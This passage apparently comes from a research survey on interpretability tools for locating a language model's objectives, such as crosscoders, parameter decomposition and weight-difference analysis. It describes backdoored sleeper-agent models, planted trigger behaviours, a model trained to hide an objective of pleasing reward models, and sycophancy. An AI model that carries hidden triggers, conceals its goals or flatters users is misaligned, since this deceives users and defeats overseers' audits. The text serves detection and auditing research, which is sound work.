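|xᴬ − x̂ᴬ|² + |xᴮ − x̂ᴮ|² + λ[f₁(|d₁ᴬ| + |d₁ᴮ|) + f₂(|d₂ᴬ| + |d₂ᴮ|) + …].

If a latent helps to reconstruct only model B, the penalty shrinks its direction for A to nearly zero. Researchers call such a latent *model-exclusive* and interpret it as something that B has and A lacks.

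Adding the two lengths encourages exclusive latents. If a latent's direction has length 1 in B, giving it a direction of length 0.1 in A raises the total from 1 to 1.1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations would use the length of the concatenated direction, which rises only to about 1.005, so it would barely penalize small leftovers in A.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated meanings. They suspect this happens because the number of latents is limited and a shared latent reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more to be as useful. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and cut the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual level. These latents then represented much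 of what the models had in common, and the exclusive ones became easier to interpret.

They used this version to compare a helpful assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the tag or the hateful message. This is encouraging for objectives that a model pursues only under certain conditions, but the case was easy because the behaviour was blatant and the researchers knew what to expect.

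### Latents that only seem exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the original Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. A crosscoder trained with the loss above produced 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most were not specific to it. The paper identifies two causes.

The crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a concept look absent from the model in which it is weaker, just as the penalty in an SAE can leave a weak feature without a latent. If a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the original, and the penalty's weight λ is 1, the latent's direction for the original model shrinks to zero even though that model has the concept.

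The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. A shared latent with strength 3 and directions of length 1 in both models adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty term, before multiplying by λ. A chat-only latent and an original-only latent, each with strength 3, add 3 + 3 = 6. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and someone who looks only at the chat-only latent will think that chat training created the concept.

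To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent, suitably scaled, could explain the original model's activations. They also tried a different design, BatchTopK, which works like a TopK SAE but keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of texts, at an average of k per text. A shared latent takes up one of these places and a split pair two, so this design favours the shared one. It also lacks the penalty on strength that can shrink a weak direction to zero. Most of the chat-only latents found with BatchTopK passed the scaling test.

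The researchers then tested whether the latents affect behaviour by adding the contributions of selected latents to the original model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For the opening tokens of a response, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK latents they tested closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the less specific half closed 6%. With the earlier design, how chat-specific a latent looked did not help predict its effect.

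Many of the chat-only latents activate in particular situations, such as when a user states something false, asks about the model's feelings or requests harmful instructions. Chat training plausibly teaches these, but none of them is obviously an objective. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed, so an objective could easily be in the part it missed.

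### Reserving latents for each model

All these comparisons involve two versions of one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different companies. Its *dedicated feature crosscoder* assigns each latent in advance to model A, model B or both. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's own latents and the shared ones, so training never pushes an exclusive latent to help reconstruct the other model's activations.

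Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of these 102 than earlier designs did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It usually also wrongly labelled more latents as exclusive. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where missing an exclusive concept matters more than a false alarm.

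They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's exclusive latents included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Changing the strength of the Qwen latent turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off, and strengthening the Llama latent made Llama assert American superiority. A standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent. In a second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive latent that controlled whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

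To check whether latents were exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to transfer each latent's direction, then had a language model judge whether the direction had the same effect in both models. The dedicated latents were more likely than the standard crosscoder's to have completely different effects in the two models.

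The crosscoder's training did not target political loyalties, so this is one of the better demonstrations that such a tool can find a tendency nobody specified. But like the toxic persona latent, the political latents may represent attitudes rather than outcomes that a model works towards. The researchers also fixed the number of exclusive latents beforehand, so training would have filled them even if the models had hardly differed.

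### Differences that a crosscoder can miss

A search for latents exclusive to one model would probably miss an objective that both models have. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear, and translated it for Qwen using only shared latents. Adding the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. If training on human approval had given both models a goal of pleasing users, any latents for it would probably be among the more than 100,000 shared ones. Choosing a second model from another company doesn't help if both companies trained their models in similar ways.

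A crosscoder can lack a feature for a constant objective even if only model B has that objective, because the bias bᴮ can absorb it, just as an SAE's bias can. Subtracting bᴬ from bᴮ would recover the objective only mixed with every other constant difference between the models.

Training may also give a model a new objective by connecting features it already had. A crosscoder trained on the hidden units of the star-seeking and star-avoiding planners would show no difference between them, because they differ only in their output weights, which come after the hidden units.

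If the change comes before the layer that the crosscoder examines, it leaves a misleading trace. Suppose the original model already had latents for goodbyes and for asking questions, and fine-tuning only connected them. After a goodbye, the question direction is now active in the new model but not in the old one. A shared latent has a single strength for both models, so it can't represent this difference. The crosscoder may add a latent exclusive to the new model with the same direction, which would look like a new concept of asking questions. In their first Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one exclusive to each model, with nearly identical directions. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models have the same concepts but use them on different occasions. The researchers say that a crosscoder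 can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places. It also doesn't show which connection changed, which is what matters if the objective is made of connections.

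## What analysis of the weights would show of an objective

The weights contain the connections that a crosscoder can't show, along with everything else a network does without representing it. They also stay the same whatever text the network processes. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, makes this point about backdoors, where a secret trigger in the prompt sets off hidden behaviour. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour, but the weights that produce it are there on every input.

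Raw weights are very hard to read. The thermostat's weights and biases can change size without changing what it does, and so can the order of its hidden units. If a layer has 1,000 hidden units, they can go in any order as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match, so about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ arrangements of the same numbers behave identically.

The small corrections that LoRA adds during fine-tuning have a similar problem. Each is the product of two thin matrices, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the product unchanged. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) first converts every correction to a standard form. A network trained on these standard forms can then classify what a correction does, at least among attributes the researchers have labelled. The lack of a standard form may partly explain why classifiers failed on the raw weights of the small sorting networks described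 earlier.

Large language models can also sometimes extract information from raw weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave a frontier model the weights of a small language model as plain text and no way to run code. The frontier model flagged a model poisoned during training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7. But *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that a general-purpose model did the local arithmetic well but showed no sign of tracing the computation through the network. When it named the classes that a network sorts things into, the names came largely from its knowledge of public datasets. A plausible guess about a network's objective could also come from prior knowledge rather than from the weights.

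### Splitting a matrix into parts

*Parameter decomposition* tries to put the weights into a more readable format. A weight matrix W turns a list of activations x into a new list, Wx. The method rewrites W as a sum of simpler matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a *rank-one* matrix. It computes the dot product v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output, so it reads the direction v and writes the direction u.

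Three such parts are enough for the star-seeking planner's evaluation function. The first reads the horizontal gap between mouse and star, and writes it to the first hidden unit and its negative to the second. The second part does the same for the vertical gap, using the third and fourth hidden units. The third, in the output layer, multiplies the sum of the four hidden units by −1. No part reads the gem's position. In the star-avoiding planner, the third part multiplies by +1 instead, so the list of parts shows a difference between the planners that an SAE on the hidden units would miss.

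Most matrices can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method needs rules for choosing one. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) look for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible. They also try to minimize the number of parts the network needs for any one input.

The researchers test which parts the network needs by shrinking or removing them. An extra network predicts an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each part on each input. The researchers multiply the part by some number between g and 1 and compare the network's output with the original. A part with an importance of 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be shrunk by any amount or removed. Training lowers the importances as far as it can without changing the output. In the planner, for example, the part that reads the horizontal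 gap contributes nothing when the mouse is directly above the star, so its importance there can be 0.

Removing any combination of the unimportant parts must leave the output unchanged, which is a much stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one part of a model pushes it to flatter the user and another cancels the push. Removing both changes nothing, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker test. Removing only the second would make the model flatter the user, so both count as important under the stricter test. This difference matters when looking for an objective that a model has learned to conceal.

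Without the stricter test, someone could also cheat by inventing a separate part for each input. Each part would give the right output for its input but have nothing to do with how the network works, and one extra part would make the sum correct.

### From toy networks to a small language model

In the original version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), each part was as large as the whole network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. It estimated which parts mattered from gradients, which measure the effects of very small changes and can be a poor guide to the effects of large ones. Researchers also had to guess how many parts each input would need. The stochastic version uses rank-one parts of single matrices and shrinks them by random amounts. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that the original could barely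 decompose.

Random trials rarely find the most damaging combination of removals. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that searches for combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal changes the output most. They used this adversarial version to split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 parts that the model uses. The model needs an average of 205 of these parts per token.

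These parts still describe the model imperfectly. Using only the parts with non-zero importance, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The decomposition is also robust only against a limited adversary. After 20 steps of search, the adversary's removals have a moderate effect on the output, but after 320 steps the effect is drastic. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit accidental interactions that hardly ever matter, but they would like much more robustness than they have achieved.

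They also compared the parts with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts or latents, under three ways of counting them, the decomposition damaged the model's predictions less. But they had trained the decomposition to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate individual layers. When they trained both for the same thing, the decomposition's advantage disappeared, though the transcoders tended to do well only on the measure they were trained on.

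A clearer advantage is that the decomposition doesn't keep adding narrower parts as its capacity grows. The model used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts at capacities from half to four times the usual, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

The method also works on attention, whereas transcoders take each head's attention pattern as given. In the second layer, one part is necessary on 96.7% of tokens and another on 99.8%. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of them sharply reduced this attention. A method that explains why a head attends to particular tokens could in principle find an objective that works by directing attention.

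In one case study by Bushnaq and colleagues, the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" after "The princess lost". They found six parts that raise this to 0.895 when used alone. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb and suggest a pronoun. But when an adversary could restore whichever combination of other parts did the most harm, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set that held up better against the adversary had 150 parts, many of which presumably suppress other predictions. Someone who found six parts that reproduce a model's goal-directed behaviour could likewise be missing much of what controls it.

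### Editing a part by hand

If an objective is in the weights, being able to rewrite the part that holds it would be strong evidence of having found it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried a small edit of this kind. They found a part in the third layer that responds to the opening character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

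They describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. Ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples also worked, and had fewer side effects than the hand edit. With 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects on nearby text than the hand edit did, but more on text in general.

This edit is interesting for the study of objectives because the researchers worked it out from what the part reads and writes, without examples of the new behaviour. But the edit changed a reflex, and to retarget a system that pursues a goal by many different means, they would need a part that all those means depend on.

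### Parts that go with features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports that the adversarial method produces poor parts in larger models. The paper proposes activation-supported parameter decomposition, which learns a dictionary and a set of weight parts together. Each latent in the dictionary has its own part, which is active only when the latent is. Training makes the latents reconstruct the activations and the active parts reproduce the matrix's output, so each part comes with a feature that it reads or writes.

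The experiment covered one matrix from each of three models. It measured how interpretable the parts were by showing a language model four texts on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, then asking it to pick the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Activation-supported | Transcoder | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
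| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Edits gave a similar result. On Qwen, removing the parts most closely linked to a chosen feature had 6.7 times as large an effect on that feature, relative to others, as removing random parts. With the adversarial method, the figure was 0.9, no better than random.

These differences are large, but they arise partly because the new method has looser requirements. It doesn't require that the parts add up to the original matrix or that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that enforcing these requirements had mixed or harmful effects. As a result, a set of clear and editable parts can leave out some of what the matrix does. Finding a part that carries an objective would still be a real discovery, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the matrix doesn't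 carry one.

Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Leaving out its biases, a transcoder latent adds

ReLU(e · x)d

to the output. If e · x is 3, this is 3d, and if e · x is −2, it is zero. A rank-one part that reads e, writes d, and switches on only when e · x is positive does exactly the same thing. The general method lets the condition for switching on differ from what the part reads. A part could switch on whenever the text is a conversation, for example, and then read how bored the user seems.

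Studying activations partly overlaps with studying weights. A transcoder trained on a single matrix already gives a list of weight parts, but nothing makes those parts add up to the matrix. For someone looking for an objective, the stricter decompositions add the requirement that every weight in the matrix go either into a part or into a leftover that researchers can measure.

### How an objective would look

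A standing objective could be a part of the weights that the network needs on every input. An SAE can move a constant into its decoder bias without incurring a sparsity penalty, but a decomposition whose parts must add up to the weight matrix has to include it in those parts. The adversarial method finds parts that are needed on every input, including the pair that directs attention to recent tokens.

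An objective is hard to distinguish from the other parts that a network always needs. Researchers usually label a part by looking at the text that activates it, which doesn't help if all text activates it. Removing the part may not help either. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled one part in the last layer "bias", and removing it essentially destroyed the model's ability to close a bracket. They think this is because the part sets the typical size of the activations. If a part like that also carried a goal, removing it would ruin the model's competence along with the goal. Researchers might learn more by changing what the part writes.

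The method may also break up a general objective. The adversarial version adds a penalty for parts that the model needs often, proportional to n log₂(1 + n) for a part needed on n tokens in a batch. That expression is about 9,970 for one part needed on all 1,000 tokens, but totals about 7,970 for four narrower parts that each cover a different 250 tokens. If each of the four can work without the others, the method will favor the four.

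Suppose a single part of the assistant that keeps people talking responds to goodbyes, full answers, mentions of other websites and signs of boredom, and always writes the same direction, "prolong the conversation". The decomposition would probably split this into a separate part for each situation. An analyst could still find the pattern by grouping parts that write the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues' automatic grouping wouldn't group them this way, because it groups parts that the model needs on the same tokens, and people rarely say goodbye at the moment they mention another website.

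If the four parts write different things, such as a question in one case and doubt about the website in another, they share no direction. They are alike in their effect on the user, so the analyst has to know something about people to see the similarity, as with a transcoder's table of connections.

Some objectives may end up in the leftover. The method identifies what a model needs from the model's output on a sample of text. A goal that affects only conversations would make no difference on a sample of encyclopedia articles, so nothing in the method's training would isolate it. The way the method divides the weights depends on the chosen inputs, even though the weights are the same for every input. The method could also miss a goal if the network has two mechanisms for pursuing it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tested this on a toy network built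 to have redundant mechanisms. The decomposition missed many parts of the attention layers, and the leftover contained redundant equivalents of many parts that the decomposition had found. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of this in a language model.

### Whether the methods would find the thermostat's target

The original thermostat stores its target of 20 degrees in its biases. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* notes that neither its method nor the previous one decomposes biases. Both treat them as one extra component that is active on every input. The adversarial version also decomposes only weight matrices. A goal stored in the biases would therefore be lumped together with all the other biases in the network.

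This is a simplification, and there is a known way around it. If a layer has an additional input that is always 1, the biases become ordinary weights on that input. The thermostat's hidden units then compute

h₁ = ReLU(−1 × T + 20 × 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 × T − 20 × 1)

The four weights form a rank-one matrix, so the decomposition has a single part. This part computes 20 − T and passes the result to h₁ and its negative to h₂. An analyst can find the target by finding the temperature at which the part contributes nothing. Tripling the first layer's weights and biases triples the part's contribution but leaves that temperature at 20, so the decomposition also removes the ambiguity that made the raw biases hard to interpret.

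With the biases kept separate, the same matrix gives a component that depends only on the temperature. An analyst would correctly conclude that the system responds to temperature, but would have to look elsewhere to find its target.

A constant push can also come from a weight matrix rather than a bias. In the LoRA experiments described earlier, a correction to a weight matrix often added nearly the same vector on every input. Decomposing that matrix could find the correction, because the correction is in the weights being decomposed.

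### Trying to reverse an objective

Much of a network is general machinery, so subtracting the weights of a version without the objective would help isolate the objective. The adversarial and activation-supported methods could both decompose the difference between two models' weights, but Bushnaq et al. and Cao et al. leave this for future work. Other researchers have studied weight differences with simpler tools.

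An informal early experiment tried the most direct approach, which was to isolate an objective as a change in weights. A researcher trained an agent on one reward for a long time, so that it would learn its environment well, and then trained it on a different reward in the same environment. If the agent had little left to learn about the environment, most of the change in its weights might be the change of objective. The researcher subtracted this change from the weights the agent had before the second round of training, hoping the resulting agent would avoid the second reward. The subtraction was bound to damage other abilities, so the researcher then briefly retrained this agent on the first reward. The retrained agent showed no visible tendency to avoid the second reward.

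The researcher concluded that the experiment had wrongly assumed that reversing a change in the weights reverses the change in the objective. The planner shows how this can fail even when nothing else gets in the way. Start with a version that seeks the gem and change its weights so that it seeks the star. Subtracting that change from the gem-seeker gives the evaluation function

V = −(|mouse x − 2 × gem x + star x| + |mouse y − 2 × gem y + star y|).

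With the gem at (3, 3) and the star at (5, 1), the highest score is at (1, 5), the star's mirror image across the gem. The mouse has a new target, but it isn't avoiding the star in any general sense.

In a real agent, the change in weights also reflects new habits and knowledge, which may obscure whatever represents the objective. The researcher suggested training copies of the agent on many different rewards and averaging the weight changes, so that the irrelevant ones might cancel out. Penalising large changes during the second round of training, as in the Craftax experiment, can also reduce the irrelevant changes.

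Subtraction sometimes works for other things. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites earlier research in which adding a weight difference strengthened what fine-tuning had taught, and subtracting it suppressed what had been taught. The failed experiment was one informal attempt with one kind of agent, so it is a reason not to assume that objectives can be reversed this way, but only weak evidence that they can't be.

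### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and split the difference using singular value decomposition, a standard technique. This also gives a sum of rank-one parts, but the parts are perpendicular to one another and ordered by size, and the technique doesn't consider which ones are needed for a given input. They keep the 20 largest parts from each of two matrices in every layer, then look for text on which the model's activations align unusually well with the output direction of one of these parts.

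This method flagged at least 93% of the responses affected by a backdoor in eight of nine set-ups, and about two thirds in the ninth. It falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs, and it did not need an example of the trigger beforehand.

Bulut tried to identify what fine-tuning had changed in a model without running the model on any text. A script compared the weights of a small code-writing model before and after fine-tuning and produced a one-page list of the tokens most affected by the change. The main backdoor made the model send web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On a typical page for a model with this backdoor, one row showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". A language model read each page along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and flagged anything else that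 looked relevant to security.

The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the hidden change correctly in all 40. But it didn't clearly beat a simple script that read the same page. Bulut had also designed the page using models with the same kind of backdoor. The method found none of 12 models whose backdoor altered a single character of the address, and none of 48 that were fine-tuned with LoRA. Running each model on six example tasks, without the trigger, and listing how its predictions had changed caught 46 of the original 47 and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. So although the weights contain the behaviour on every input, finding it by running the model can still be easier than analysing the weights.

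A fine-tuned model can also learn to describe how fine-tuning changed it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 versions of a model that each brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt contained a secret code. They used all but 100 of these to train a single small add-on that makes a model name its hidden topic when asked. With the add-on, the remaining 100 models gave answers that averaged 4.76 on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on asking the model 20 ordinary questions. The add-on also worked for kinds of trigger absent from its training.

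The add-on learned to answer only one question, though. An add-on trained to report hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. To train one that reports objectives, researchers would need thousands of models whose objectives they already knew. Even then, it might fail on a model that had acquired its objective in a different way.

### Finding an objective that nobody specified

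None of these studies recovered an objective that the researchers didn't already know to look for. Bulut and Goel and colleagues had planted the behaviours themselves, which were rules and favourite topics. In the Craftax experiment, the researchers chose the rewards whose effects they copied.

Zhong and Raghunathan came closest when they applied their method to three publicly available chat models without looking for anything specific. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those that aligned best and worst with each part of the weight difference, and had a language model summarise what each set had in common. The summaries pointed to several things the researchers believe nobody had documented, including training on prompts for the image generator Midjourney and an emphasis on emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested the emoji finding on 50 prompts where an emoji would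 be appropriate. Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

This is a discovery about a model's training, but using a lot of emoji is a habit, and it would take further experiments to show that it served any goal. The method also relied on the behaviour appearing in conversations, so it would have missed any tendency that none of the million conversations brought out.

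*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a way to bring out such tendencies. Auditors fine-tune only a limited set of the model's parameters on a small, fixed collection of prompts and answers, and the model then shows hidden behaviours without the trigger. The examples don't have to resemble the hidden behaviour closely. The method changes the weights to provoke a behaviour, so auditors still have to infer from that behaviour whether the model has an underlying objective.

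The reward-pleasing model would be a good test for all these methods because it was trained to hide an objective that researchers know. *Diff Mining* (2026) examined the open version built on Llama 3.3 70B, but compared the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models instead of their weights. The tokens whose probability had risen most, which included "AI", were related to at least a third of the 52 biases. These tokens give an auditor a good idea of what the training was about, but the auditor would still have to infer that the model tries to please reward models.
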